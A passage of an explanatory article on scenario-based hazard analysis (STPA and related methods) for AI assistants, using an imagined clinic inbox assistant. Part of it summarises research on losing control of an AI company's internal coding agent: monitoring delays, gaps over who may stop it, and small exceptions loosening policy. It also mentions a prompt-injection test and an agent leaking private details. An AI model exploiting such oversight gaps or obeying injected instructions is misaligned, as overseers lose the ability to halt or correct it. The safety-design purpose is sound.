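# Scenario-based hazard analysis of AI assistants before deployment

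## What it means to analyse hazards before an assistant is used

Hazard analysis means working out how the use of a system could harm people. Analysts do this before the system is deployed, while its designers can still change it. Safety engineers have had techniques for this since the 1950s and apply them in fields such as aviation. In scenario-based hazard analysis, analysts describe concrete situations the system may encounter and trace, step by step, how each could end in harm.

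An AI assistant is a system built on a language model that answers, advises or acts through tools on behalf of a person. Hazard analysis is still rare for such products. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, observe that outside traditional safety-critical fields most studies only discuss how one might apply it. Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, held eleven interviews with practitioners, who described obstacles including time pressure, a lack of tools and a poor fit with how companies now develop software. Hong and colleagues think the neglect is harmful. They say developers often describe a problem as an unforeseeable, unintended consequence when they know only that nobody foresaw it.

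### An assistant in a clinic

The method is easiest to follow on a single case. Picture a small clinic with three doctors, a nurse, two receptionists and a practice manager. Patients send about 120 messages a day to a shared inbox, and the clinic plans to give that inbox to an AI assistant. Neither the clinic nor the assistant exists, but the division of work between them is of an ordinary kind:

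| Task of the assistant | May it act without asking? | Who checks, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Sort messages into administrative and clinical, and flag any that seem urgent | Yes | The nurse reads clinical and flagged messages at ten and at three; nobody rereads the administrative ones |
| Draft replies | No | A receptionist sends, edits or discards each administrative draft; the nurse does the same for clinical ones |
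| Move a routine visit at the patient's written request, to a free slot with the same clinician at most seven days later, and email a confirmation | Yes | The practice manager reads a log of these moves on Fridays |
| Cancel a visit, or move one that a clinician has marked time-critical | No | A receptionist approves or refuses each change in a queue |

The assistant has access to names, dates of birth, contact details and the appointment calendar. It cannot open clinical notes or make phone calls. The receptionists work with it all day. The doctors and the nurse mostly see its work as entries in their calendars, and the patients, who had no say in whether the clinic used it, see its work as emails from the clinic. An outside supplier runs the assistant and replaces its underlying language model a few times a year.

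### Losses, hazards and scenarios

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to one modern method of hazard analysis, starts with losses, which are outcomes that the people with a stake in the system will not accept. Examples are injury, death, property damage, leaked information and a ruined reputation. These people choose the losses before any analysis begins. The clinic example needs only two losses, injury to a patient and disclosure of private records.

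A hazard is a state of the whole system, people included, that leads to a loss under unfavourable conditions. Suppose a patient who has had minor surgery asks to move her wound check. The assistant books her for Tuesday but makes an error and writes "Thursday" in the confirmation, so she stays at home on Tuesday. The hazard is the resulting state, in which the clinic has a patient who needs a visit, has not had it, and does not know that she missed it. If the wound is infected and she ends up in hospital, her injury is the loss. The error would not have led to a hazard if she had noticed it and rung the clinic, and the hazard would not have led to a loss if the wound had healed cleanly.

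The distinction identifies what the designers can control. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear power plant, whose engineers cannot change the wind or move the nearby city but can control whether the plant releases radioactive material. Similarly, the clinic cannot control whether a wound becomes infected, but it can control whether a patient who needs a visit gets one.

Newcomers tend to write down causes where hazards should stand. "Brake failure" and "operator is distracted" are causes in Leveson and Thomas's scheme, and so is "the assistant writes the wrong day". An analyst who starts from a list of such causes will find only the routes to harm that were already on the list, whereas "a patient who needs a visit has none" also covers routes that nobody has yet thought of. A hazard must also be a state that nobody ever wants. "Aircraft in flight" fails this test, since flying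 is what aircraft are for, and "the assistant can change the calendar" fails it for the same reason. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the first list to about seven to ten entries. The clinic could begin with four:

- A patient who needs a visit does not have one in time.
- An urgent message waits while no clinician knows of it.
- A patient follows medical advice that no clinician has approved.
- Private information about a patient is within reach of someone with no right to it.

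Hong and colleagues searched broadly for hazards in an everyday assistant that recommends hiking trails. Using a language model to help with the drafting, they identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and then merged the hazards into 50. One of the 50 is that the system recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions, which they say they would have missed without a systematic search. Another is that the system lacks a central dashboard for monitoring. Leveson and Thomas's rule would class this as a missing safeguard that might let a hazard arise, not as a hazard itself. A broad search finds more, but someone then has to sort the results.

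A scenario describes a course of events, including the setting, actors and conditions, in which analysts examine the system. For example, it is the morning after a public holiday, one receptionist is off sick, and 300 messages are waiting. A patient writes to ask if she can move her wound check to next week, and adds in her last line that the dressing feels hot.

A loss scenario goes further and describes what causes a hazard and how it may lead to a loss. In this one, the assistant sorts the message as administrative because it begins by asking for a new date. No clinician has marked the visit time-critical, so the assistant postpones it by six days without asking anyone. The nurse reads only clinical and flagged messages, and the manager will check the log on Friday but see an entry that looks normal, so the infection has six days to spread. To prevent this, the designers might forbid the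 assistant to move a visit when the message mentions a symptom, or have someone reread the administrative messages. They can also test the assistant on this exact message before release.

### What other examinations answer

Buyers of an assistant will more often see a benchmark score than a hazard analysis. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and the score is the proportion a system gets right, which lets buyers compare it with its rivals. If the clinic's assistant sorts 98 per cent of test messages correctly, and real messages resemble the test, two or three a day will still go to the wrong pile. The score doesn't show whether that matters, because that depends on who looks at the pile.

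Real messages may also differ from those in the test. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a committee of experts in the United States, describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease from images. It matched human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons related to the surroundings and the people that its evaluators discovered only in the field. The accuracy figure was sound, but it did not measure whether the clinics could use the system.

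In red-teaming, people act as adversaries to find out whether, and how, someone could get the assistant to do something forbidden. A red team might email the clinic a message with hidden instructions to forward the whole inbox. If the assistant obeys, the clinic learns that the attack works, which discussion alone could not have settled. But the patient with the hot dressing isn't attacking anyone, so a team looking for attacks has little reason to write her message. Scenario analysis can still use a successful attack as one step in a loss scenario, and red teams can use loss scenarios to get an idea of where an attack would do harm.

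Investigators of an incident ask how a particular loss came about. They have logs and witnesses, which give them much better evidence than anyone who speculates in advance, but they can start only after the loss has happened. Leveson and Thomas have a separate method for this work. Findings from past incidents are still useful before release. Martelaro and colleagues suggest that teams beginning a hazard analysis would benefit from knowing what went wrong with similar earlier products, which they could look up in collections such as the AI Incident Database.

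A team can use a list of risk types, with headings such as privacy, bias or misinformation, to check which sorts of harm it has forgotten to consider. But the team can't tell from the heading "privacy" how one patient's test result would reach another patient's inbox in this clinic, or where to put the safeguard. Similarly, Hong and colleagues think that developers who use templates and brainstorming tools to foresee harm from machine learning find the fairly obvious harms that come with a product's overall purpose, but mostly look at the model and overlook monitoring, human oversight and changes to the interface.

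Scenario analysis is narrower in scope than a list of hazards. It identifies how a particular clinic, with its own assistant and staff, could come to a loss, and where someone could interrupt the course of events. These scenarios are possibilities, and an analyst cannot tell from a convincing scenario how often it will occur.

### When every part works

Older hazard analysis tools start from a system's parts and what may go wrong with them. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the components, ask how each could fail, and trace the effects of each failure on the whole system. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method familiar from chemical plants, a team looks for departures from the intended operation rather than broken components. In 2019 slides introducing her own approach, Leveson wrote that the tools in general use were 40 to 65 years old.

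These tools treat an accident as a chain of events. In Leveson and Thomas's example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and the fragments injure someone. Engineers can prevent the injury by breaking any link in the chain, for instance by using thicker metal or putting a barrier around the tank. This approach worked well for electromechanical machinery, as Leveson and Thomas acknowledge. The problem is its assumptions, above all that the parts work independently and behave the same in the whole system as they do alone.

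The Mars Polar Lander, an unmanned spacecraft, was lost even though its sensors behaved as expected and its software met its requirements. The software was meant to shut off the descent engines as soon as sensors on the landing legs signalled that the craft had touched the ground. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected of such sensors, but nobody had written it into the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. The programmers, however, had started it early to even out the load on the processor. It treated the false signals as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

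A more ordinary case comes from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices worked as intended and disabled them. The ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

Something similar could happen at the clinic in a single morning. At nine, a receptionist learns that the nurse will be away on Thursday, so she prints Thursday's list and starts ringing the patients on it. At ten, a patient emails to move her wound check, and the assistant books her into a Thursday slot that still shows as free. At eleven, the receptionist finishes her calls and closes Thursday in the calendar. The patient was not on the printed list, so nobody rings her, and she arrives on Thursday to find the nurse away. The receptionist was prompt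 and thorough, and the assistant kept to its permissions, so a test of either one alone would have found nothing wrong.

An assistant can also be unreliable without being unsafe. If it crashes every Monday but the receptionists go back to reading the mail themselves, the patients may be no worse off.

Leveson and Thomas also point out that calculating the probability of an accident from the failure rates of a system's parts requires treating the failures as random events, an assumption that fits neither software nor people. Evaluators can count a language model's wrong answers, but the error rate they find applies only to the messages they tried, even if the model seems random because it can give different answers to the same message. The assistant's error rate may also affect the error rates of the people who check its work. A receptionist who has approved 400 good drafts in a row may well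 read the next one less closely.

For reasons like these, researchers shifted their attention from parts to interactions, and from the machine to the organisation around it. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes risk management as the work of a whole hierarchy, from legislators through managers and work planners to operators, under pressure from fast technological change. Two later methods matter most for assistants. Analysts use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to look for hazards in how a system is controlled, and FRAM (the Functional Resonance Analysis Method) to look for hazards in how ordinary variations in linked activities combine.

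### A workplace that does not exist yet

To write the story of the closed Thursday, an analyst has to know how the receptionists handle a nurse's absence. Watching them shows how the clinic runs today, without the assistant, but the receptionists will work differently once the clinic starts using it. They may stop reading the inbox altogether. They may lose the habit of noticing which patients write more often than usual, and a new receptionist may never acquire it.

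David Woods and Sidney Dekker named this the envisioned world problem in 2000. They asked how studies of present practice can inform a design when the new technology will transform that practice, what it means to be an expert, and how things fail. *Addressing the envisioned world problem* (Miller and Feigh, 2019) quotes their question.

Miller and Feigh list four difficulties from this earlier work, all of which would arise in the clinic. People imagine different versions of the future. The manager pictures one receptionist fewer, while the receptionists picture more time for the patients at the desk. Each version is vague, and nobody has decided, for instance, who answers when a patient replies to an automatic confirmation. The versions may also contradict what research has found about such changes. Finally, those who favour the new system tend to be overconfident, expecting only the consequences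 they predicted.

Electronic health records are a cautionary example. The problems that Miller and Feigh cite include more time spent entering data, screens that did not match the way clinicians work, and interference with the conversation between doctor and patient. Staff who receive such a system invent workarounds, so they end up working in ways that neither they nor the designers had planned. Miller and Feigh conclude that designers should work out what the future work will demand before they shape the technology. This order is sensible but not proven, since they support it with reasoning and one case study from human spaceflight.

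The longer one waits to study a system, the less one can still change it, though studying it would be simpler once it exists. Dekker and Woods explained this problem in 1999 in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. They faced it in air traffic control, where planners wanted pilots to choose their own routes and controllers to step in only for exceptions. No such system existed yet, so Dekker and Woods invented a "future incident", a failure or near miss that could happen if the plans were carried out, and gave it to experts.

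One study brought together four working controllers, with nearly 14 years of experience on average, a flight dispatcher and a pilot. The group had maps of the future airspace, still pictures of a future radar screen and mocked-up pages from future handbooks. In the scenario, one aircraft near two crossing streams of traffic lost its radio and possibly its altitude reporting too. The controllers considered taking command of all the incoming aircraft, but one foresaw "a mad scramble". Having every pilot announce each manoeuvre would flood them with messages. If they took over only the nearest few aircraft, two sets of rules would apply in the same airspace. A general warning to the others would be of little use, since nobody knew what the silent aircraft was going to do, and one controller eventually asked whether they had to do anything at all.

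Dekker and Woods concluded that the plan put controllers in a double bind: they could not justify stepping in early, and by the time they could, too little time remained. The study was exploratory, and six people around a still picture, with no clock running, cannot show how often real controllers would fail. Its strengths are that the fault it examined could occur under any version of the plan and that the participants knew the work. To the objection that controllers would learn to cope, Dekker and Woods replied that practice might help a little but could not remove a dilemma created by the arrangement itself. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The clinic's receptionists would be in a comparable position, since the assistant handles the routine moves and they step in for the rest.

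Sources differ somewhat on how much can be foreseen. Hong and colleagues believe that a systematic search can find many problems that seem unforeseeable. The National Academies committee is more cautious about abnormal situations, which are rare and often arise from subtle interactions that are hard to anticipate. The two views may concern different events. A careful person can spot the danger of a trail recommendation in bad weather in an afternoon, but spotting the closed Thursday takes someone who knows how the receptionists use a printed list.

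### Three kinds of breakdown

Analysts need some way of prompting themselves for causes, and for assistants a division into three is useful.

In a control breakdown, a person or mechanism meant to limit the assistant acts wrongly, too late or not at all. The clinic's receptionist has to approve every cancellation. One Monday she finds 90 changes in the queue and approves them in batches, including the cancellation of a visit that a doctor had marked time-critical.

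In an interpretation breakdown, the person misreads the assistant, or the assistant misreads the person or the situation. Suppose the assistant labels a message "done" as soon as a reply is sent. The nurse takes the label to mean that a colleague has dealt with the medical side and moves on to the next message.

In a coordination breakdown, each party does its part acceptably, but the parts do not fit together. The closed Thursday is an example. A rule that the receptionist closes the day in the calendar before she starts ringing would have helped that patient, but stricter approval or a clearer label would not have.

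Real events often combine the three kinds of breakdown. Leveson and Thomas describe the landing of a Tupolev airliner in Moscow in 2012. The touchdown was soft and there was a crosswind, so the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. This prevented the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the runway, from deploying. The pilots assumed the reversers had deployed as usual. With little runway left, they raised the engine power to stop sooner, but the aircraft accelerated forward and eventually hit a highway embankment. A safeguard against reverse thrust in the air had blocked it on the ground, which is a breakdown of control. The pilots misread the state of their aircraft, which is a breakdown of interpretation. The third breakdown was in how a gentle landing, a crosswind and a sensible safety switch fit together, although none of them was alarming alone.

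## Breakdowns of control

According to Leveson and Thomas, a loss happens because nothing kept the system within the limits that would have prevented it. STPA applies this view in four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards, map who controls what, look for commands that could create a hazard, and write loss scenarios that explain how those commands could arise.

### Mapping who controls what

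The clinic has already identified its two losses and four hazards, which is most of the first step. It still has to restate each hazard as a constraint, a condition that the system must meet. For example, "a patient who needs a visit does not have one in time" becomes "every patient who needs a visit has one in time". Leveson and Thomas add a second kind of constraint for when the first fails: if a patient has lost her visit, someone must find out and offer her another before she comes to harm. They advise against naming a solution this early. Requiring a receptionist to reread every confirmation would be premature, because there may be a cheaper way to meet the same constraint.

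The second step is to draw the control structure, a map of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. A controller is any person, organisation or device that gives commands to achieve a goal. Commands go down the page and feedback goes up, so a controller has authority over those below it. The assistant is in the middle of the clinic's map because it takes commands from the staff and gives commands to the calendar.

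| Controller | What it controls | Commands going down | Feedback coming up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice manager | Assistant | Set what it may do without asking | Log of moved visits, on Fridays |
| Supplier | Assistant | Replace the language model | None in the plan |
| Doctors and nurse | Assistant | Mark a visit time-critical | Entries in their calendars |
| Receptionists | Assistant | Approve or refuse a cancellation; send, edit or discard a draft | Queue of proposed changes and drafts |
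| Assistant | Calendar and emails to patients | Move a routine visit; send a confirmation | Incoming messages; free slots |

The map lists the commands that people can give, but Leveson and Thomas warn against assuming that those commands will be obeyed. A receptionist can refuse a cancellation, but the later steps cover whether she will.

They also note that drawing the map is sometimes enough to expose a flaw. At the clinic, only the practice manager can change what the assistant may do, and she sees its actions only once a week. The receptionists work beside it all day but can refuse only what it submits to them. The supplier replaces the model but receives no feedback. Worst of all, no row contains a command to stop. If the assistant starts sending wrong dates, the receptionist who notices has to find the manager or ring the supplier.

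The clinic therefore adds a pause command to its plan. Any receptionist can use it to stop the assistant until someone switches it back on. Leveson and Thomas describe the trade-off. If several people can stop a process, none of them has to wait for permission, but each may assume that another has already acted. A single chain of command makes responsibility clearer but slows the reaction.

### Commands that create a hazard

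In the third step, the analyst takes each command in turn and asks when it would be unsafe. An unsafe control action is a command that creates a hazard by being given, withheld, mistimed, or ended too early or too late. Two of the clinic's commands give these entries:

| Command | Withheld | Given | Mistimed | Ended too early or too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant moves a visit | The patient has written that she cannot come on the day | The patient's message mentions a new symptom | The original time of the visit has already passed | Does not apply, since a move has no duration |
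| Receptionist pauses the assistant | The assistant is sending out wrong dates | Urgent messages are coming in and nobody else is reading the inbox | Patients have already missed their visits | She ends the pause before the supplier has corrected the fault, or leaves it on while messages pile up |

A full entry names the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard that could follow. Specifying the context takes most of the work, because moving visits is the assistant's job and becomes unsafe only in certain circumstances, such as when the message mentions a new symptom. Leveson and Thomas insist that the context describe the actual situation, not what the controller believes it to be. "The assistant moves a visit when it mistakes the message for an administrative one" would be a bad entry, because it already contains one explanation and the analyst might not look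 for others.

Leveson and Thomas would keep the moved wound check in the table even though the manager reads the log on Fridays, because STPA is a worst-case method, and in the worst case that safeguard fails or comes too late. Each entry kept in the table yields a constraint on one controller. For example, the assistant must not move a visit when the patient's message mentions a new symptom.

Leveson and Thomas say that the four types of unsafe command, which form the column headings, are provably complete. An analyst can still overlook a context under any of them. For example, someone who has never seen the clinic on a busy morning could easily miss the danger of pausing the assistant then. The clinic introduced the pause command as a safety measure, but it has as many entries as any other command.

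Hong and colleagues applied a similar checklist to the hiking assistant, for when data scientists replace its language model. The data scientists might upgrade too soon because they trust the new version and have not checked how it works with the source of trail data, or too late because they have too much data and no clear priorities. The exercise also revealed that nothing in the researchers' own design ensured that an operator would regularly check the monitoring dashboard they had added, or keep checking it after too many notifications. The clinic's supplier is in much the same position as the data scientists, and it has no duty to tell the receptionists when it replaces the model.

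### Why a controller gives the wrong command

In the fourth step, analysts explain the unsafe commands using the idea of a process model, which is what a controller believes about the thing it controls. The controller chooses commands by applying its rules to these beliefs, and feedback is supposed to keep the beliefs up to date. In a machine the beliefs are stored values, but they can still be wrong. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an automatic brake on an airliner. While the anti-skid system is operating, the measured wheel speed may drop to zero for a moment. If the brake controller takes this correct reading to mean that the aircraft has stopped, it will not brake, even though the aircraft is still rolling down the runway.

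The clinic's assistant treats a visit as routine unless a clinician has marked it time-critical. A missing mark can mean that the doctor decided the visit could wait or that she has not got round to marking it, and the assistant cannot tell which. Its process model is therefore wrong whenever a doctor books an urgent visit at the end of the day and plans to mark it the next morning.

A language model has no labelled value for "routine" that an analyst can look up, as an engineer can look up a brake controller's value for "stopped". The analyst can instead list the information the assistant would need to give the command safely, and then check whether it receives that information. The same check works for people. For example, a receptionist who pauses the assistant needs to know that the pause took effect. Leveson and Thomas describe controllers that assume an earlier command worked because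 they receive no feedback to the contrary.

Practitioners complained to John Thomas, the handbook's co-author, that finding unsafe commands was orderly while writing scenarios felt improvised. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, answers them with a more formal procedure. The analyst starts from one unsafe command and goes round the control loop, writing a broad scenario for each of four places where things can go wrong. For the command "the assistant moves a wound check when the patient's message mentions a new symptom", the four are:

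- **The controller.** The assistant receives the sentence about the hot dressing and moves the visit anyway. Its instructions tell it to move routine visits on request and do not mention symptoms.
- **The feedback.** The patient has a symptom, but the assistant does not learn of it. She sent a photograph of the wound, and the assistant reads only text.
- **The path of the command.** The assistant does not order the move, but the calendar receives such an order. An earlier request got stuck during an outage and now goes through.
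- **The controlled process.** No order reaches the calendar, yet the visit moves. The calendar software shifts it automatically when someone changes the nurse's working hours.

The assistant behaves correctly in the last two scenarios, so an analyst who thinks only about its mistakes would probably never write them. Thomas gives a fixed wording for each combination of the four places and the four types of unsafe command, making sixteen patterns. A reviewer can look for gaps by checking which patterns the analyst has left empty. Thomas also has the team look for remedies while the scenarios are still broad, before asking for detailed causes. For example, a rule that sends any message with an attachment to the nurse would deal with the photograph, regardless of why the assistant cannot read it.

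Thomas demonstrates the procedure on the Mars Polar Lander. If sensors that work as specified signal a landing in mid-air, they must have picked up a strong enough vibration, so the analyst can ask the engineers specifically what could shake the legs during the descent. Their answers would include the jolt of the parachute and the unfolding of the legs. Thomas already knew the cause of the accident when he chose the example, so it illustrates the reasoning but does not prove that a team would have found the fault in advance.

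Better evidence would come from projects where nobody knew the answer. Thomas lists fourteen, from nuclear power to cars and online services, and says that in each one the procedure found critical scenarios that others had overlooked. He is assessing his own method, however, and gives no counts. He acknowledges that the procedure has more rules and takes longer to teach, and that he does not know whether it takes longer to carry out.

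### When a stop comes too late

The receptionist's pause helps only if it comes in time. Someone has to notice the fault, decide what to do and do it, so the pause works only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm.

Suppose heavy snow is forecast and several hundred patients write to move their routine visits. The assistant moves one visit every 20 seconds and emails a confirmation, but a fault makes it write the wrong day in each email. Under the original plan, the manager would check the log on Friday, but the log lists only the moves, not the wording of the emails. Suppose a receptionist instead checks the queue of outgoing messages every 30 minutes. At three messages a minute, up to 90 wrong confirmations go out before she sees the first. She then spends five minutes asking a colleague whether this is a fault, and another 15 go out. Even if the pause takes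 effect at once, up to 105 patients have the wrong day.

That is the worst case for a receptionist who spots the fault at her first check. A fault is equally likely to begin at any point between two checks, so on average she would find 45 wrong messages instead of 90. If she recognises the fault at only half of her checks, she takes 30 minutes longer on average to notice it, which adds 90 messages, provided requests keep coming.

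How bad this is depends on the time until the harm, which is the right-hand side of the inequality. A wrong date does no harm until the patient misses her visit. If the first of these visits is tomorrow, the receptionists have the rest of the day to ring 105 people, which takes a little over five hours at three minutes a call. If the fault had put one patient's details into another patient's email, the loss would have occurred as soon as the email was sent, and no pause could have been fast enough to prevent it.

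The clinic can change either side of the inequality. It can tell receptionists to pause the assistant first and ask afterwards, which saves the five minutes. It can hold every confirmation in an outbox for 40 minutes, so that a pause after 35 minutes still catches the first wrong one. Or it can slow the assistant down. If the receptionists can comfortably correct ten errors by telephone and the delay is 35 minutes, the assistant may send at most one confirmation every three and a half minutes. On an ordinary day this limit would hardly delay replies, since 120 messages over eight hours is one every four minutes and only some ask for a new date. On the day before the snow, it would leave most patients waiting for an answer, including some who need their visits soon.

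### A coding agent inside an AI company

Delay is also prominent in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), which examines how an AI company could lose control of a much more powerful assistant, its own coding agent. AI companies let such agents write and run software for their staff, sometimes with access to the systems that train and monitor them. The paper defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

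The company in their analysis is a composite based on documents that developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI have published about their models and safety policies, research on controlling AI systems, and laws including California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks. They gave it a reasonable set of safeguards and examined what could still go wrong. Automated monitors watch the agent, people review its code before it joins the shared codebase, unusual commands need approval, and at least some agents run in restricted environments.

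The control structure has three controllers. A safety and security oversight team is at the top, a software engineer gives the agent its tasks, and the agent changes the company's codebase. The analysis covers seven commands, with unsafe control actions derived from six losses and eight hazards. In one of these unsafe actions, the oversight team stops the agent only after it has produced harmful output. The team may have seen the need to stop it in time but been delayed by the company's decision-making procedure. The warning may have been waiting in a queue. Or other automated systems may have picked up the agent's output before the stop arrived, in which case stopping the agent no longer contains the damage.

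According to OpenAI's description of its own monitoring, one of the documents behind the composite, human review happens about 30 minutes after an interaction ends. Some agents work on a task for hours. If the whole task counts as one interaction, a harmful step near the start could go hours without human review.

One of the eight hazards is a general version of this problem, in which the agent works faster than the overseers can detect and intervene. The first constraint that Carlucci and colleagues derive from it requires the overseers' delay to be shorter than the agent's "operational velocity", which compares a time with a speed. They presumably mean the time the agent needs to do harm. The next constraint is more practical. If the overseers fall behind, the system must slow the agent down or hold back its output until they catch up, as the clinic's outbox does.

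In this company, both the engineer and the oversight team can stop the agent. One loss scenario, which Leveson and Thomas warn of, is that each controller assumes the other is dealing with the problem. Another begins with a false alarm. Someone stops an agent that was working normally, colleagues lose confidence in the overseers, and they are more likely to resist the next justified stop. The clinic should expect the same if a receptionist pauses the assistant twice in a week when nothing is wrong.

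Carlucci and colleagues had a language model draft about 250 loss scenarios and checked them. They then used a second instance of the model to group the scenarios into 35 general patterns. They regard the result as a list of candidates. They did not observe any of the scenarios in a real company and declined to rank them by likelihood or severity because the necessary data are not public.

### Who holds the controls

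Analysts who study a late stop assume that somebody has the authority to stop. Carlucci and colleagues used STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) to examine how the published documents cover such matters. C. H. Fleming set out the method in a 2015 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts apply it to a concept of operations, which describes how an organisation intends to run a system before the details exist. They check whether each control loop is complete, whether someone holds each safety responsibility, and whether the controllers fit together.

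AI developers do not publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues compiled one from safety frameworks, model documentation, risk reports and legislation. Where the sources did not name a controller or a feedback channel, the researchers recorded the absence instead of guessing. This process identified about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. A second pass compares the requirements with outside evidence, such as research and whistleblower accounts, and classifies each requirement as met, violated or unknown. It treats every unknown as something the company should disclose.

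The public documents are fairly detailed about monitoring and access controls and much thinner on who is in charge of them. They mention four tasks without naming anyone to carry them out:

- maintaining the policy on what the model may access,
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires,
- pausing or restricting the model when confidence in it drops,
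- reporting incidents to the regulator.

The documents also describe mechanisms that enforce rules, such as lists of permitted commands, but don't identify who writes the rules. Reviewers look at each code change separately, so a series of small exceptions could loosen the policy without anyone noticing their combined effect. A named officer may approve the early use of a model before its audit is complete, but the documents name nobody with the power to reduce its use.

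These are gaps in what companies have published. The companies may well have people doing all of these jobs, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge. But outsiders cannot rely on a stop when companies have not published who may order it. The risk summaries and incident reports, at least, are legal duties, which one would expect outsiders to be able to check.

The clinic can examine its own plan in the same way. Under the plan, the assistant may move "routine" visits, but nobody is responsible for keeping the definition of "routine" up to date. The manager can widen the assistant's permissions when things go well, but the plan does not specify when she must narrow them again or who would do so while she is on holiday.

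### Rules that act before the assistant does

When an action causes immediate harm, as disclosing a record does, a limit has to take effect before the assistant acts. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, use STPA to derive such limits. Their example, an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar, is similar to the clinic's assistant. The agent has tools for listing events, changing them and sending emails. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a meeting with a colleague. Without any attack or tool failure, the agent correctly moves the meeting but mentions the medical appointment in its email to colleagues.

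The analysis begins with the people concerned and what they value. The user values privacy, so one loss is the leakage of private information. The other participants value timely communication, so another is that they hear of a change too late. From these losses Doshi and colleagues derive two requirements in ordinary language: notification emails contain only the essential details, and the agent promptly tells everyone concerned about a change. A language model could receive both as instructions and would probably follow them most of the time. To get a guarantee, the researchers translate them into rules that ordinary software can check:

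1. The details of an event are private to anyone not taking part in it, as is anything derived from them, and no email may contain information private to its recipient.
2. Every change to an event must be followed directly by one email to each participant.

A program separate from the agent would inspect each tool call before it runs. It would block some calls, require others, allow harmless ones without asking, and refer doubtful ones to the user. For instance, it could let the first email after a change go out automatically but require the user's consent to include private information. Doshi and colleagues want to keep these questions rare because people who receive too many stop reading them.

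The clinic could use rules of all four kinds. The program blocks any move of more than seven days. After each move, it requires a confirmation with the date copied directly from the calendar entry. The language model therefore never writes the date, so the fault on the day before the snow cannot occur. The program allows ordinary moves, but after the tenth in half an hour it asks a receptionist to confirm the rest.

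The hot dressing is harder to handle with a rule. To enforce "Never move a visit when the message mentions a symptom", the program would first have to identify which messages mention one, and the obvious way to do that is with a language model. The guarantee would then be only as reliable as that model's judgement. Doshi and colleagues face this problem with privacy. Their rules depend on labels that identify which data are confidential, how trustworthy a source is and what each tool can do. They propose that every tool supply these labels, and accept that a company could trust the labels from its own tools more than those from other companies' tools.

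They tested the idea in Alloy, a language for describing a system in logic so that software can search for violations. Without the rules, the search quickly found sequences of steps in which private data was emailed to an outsider. With the rules, it found none, while harmless sequences, such as rescheduling an event and notifying the participants, remained possible. The search was exhaustive only up to a set length, and it examined a model of the agent. The program that would intercept a working assistant's tool calls does not exist yet. So the test shows that the rules are consistent and leave the agent able to do its job, but it does not show whether the labels would be right in a real inbox.

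### Different maps and missing knowledge

STPA leaves much to the analyst's judgement. One analyst may treat the clinic's patient as a controller, because her request starts a move, while another may treat the request as information that the assistant receives. Leveson and Thomas reply that mistakes about who controls whom usually make little difference. If the analyst classes the request as information, the third step will not cover a missing or late request, but the fourth step requires the analyst to consider missing and late information, which leads to the same scenario.

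This is a good answer when an arrow has the wrong label, but it does not help an analyst who leaves the supplier off the map. Nothing in the later steps would then prompt her to ask about a change of model, unless she happened to trace another scenario back to it. Carlucci and colleagues concede that other analysts working from the same sources would plausibly arrive at different control structures and different hazards, but they defend the method because it makes these judgements open to inspection. A receptionist can look at the clinic's map and immediately see that somebody is missing, which she could hardly do with a single risk score. Thomas claims that his formal scenarios make the results depend less on the analyst, but only experiments with several analysts could show by how much.

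A more practical objection is that the method requires knowledge that outsiders do not have. Carlucci and colleagues found this less of an obstacle than they had feared. The public documents were enough to draw a plausible control structure and identify meaningful hazards, but not to establish whether any of those hazards occurs in practice. For that, an auditor would need figures such as the time between an alert and an intervention, or the number of accumulated exceptions to the rules. Publishing all of this could help an attacker, so they propose summary figures for the public and the full data for an auditor bound to confidentiality.

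The supplier doesn't know that a receptionist works from a printed list, and the clinic doesn't know how the supplier tests a new model. Thomas allows for such gaps by having a small team trained in STPA question people who know the system, who don't have to learn the method themselves. In one project, the system experts needed less than 15 minutes to explain why a controller might give a particular unsafe command. The clinic can easily get such answers from its receptionists, but it has less influence over the supplier. Thomas suggests that contracts could require his scenario classes, which the clinic would have to insist on before signing.

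## Breakdowns of interpretation

A controller, whether a person or the assistant, can receive all the feedback, misinterpret it, and act on false beliefs. Another approval step may not help, because the approver could be the one who has misunderstood.

### Four kinds of misunderstanding

A clinic nurse opens the inbox and sees "0 urgent" at the top. She takes this to mean that no patient has an urgent problem, but the AI assistant has counted only the messages it has sorted so far, and 40 more are waiting. Clearer wording, such as "0 urgent, 40 not yet sorted", would probably prevent this misreading.

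A person can also understand every word the assistant writes and still misjudge its competence. Suppose a receptionist sees that the assistant replies fluently in Portuguese, so she stops passing Portuguese messages to the doctor who speaks the language. But nobody has tested whether the assistant recognises an emergency described in Portuguese.

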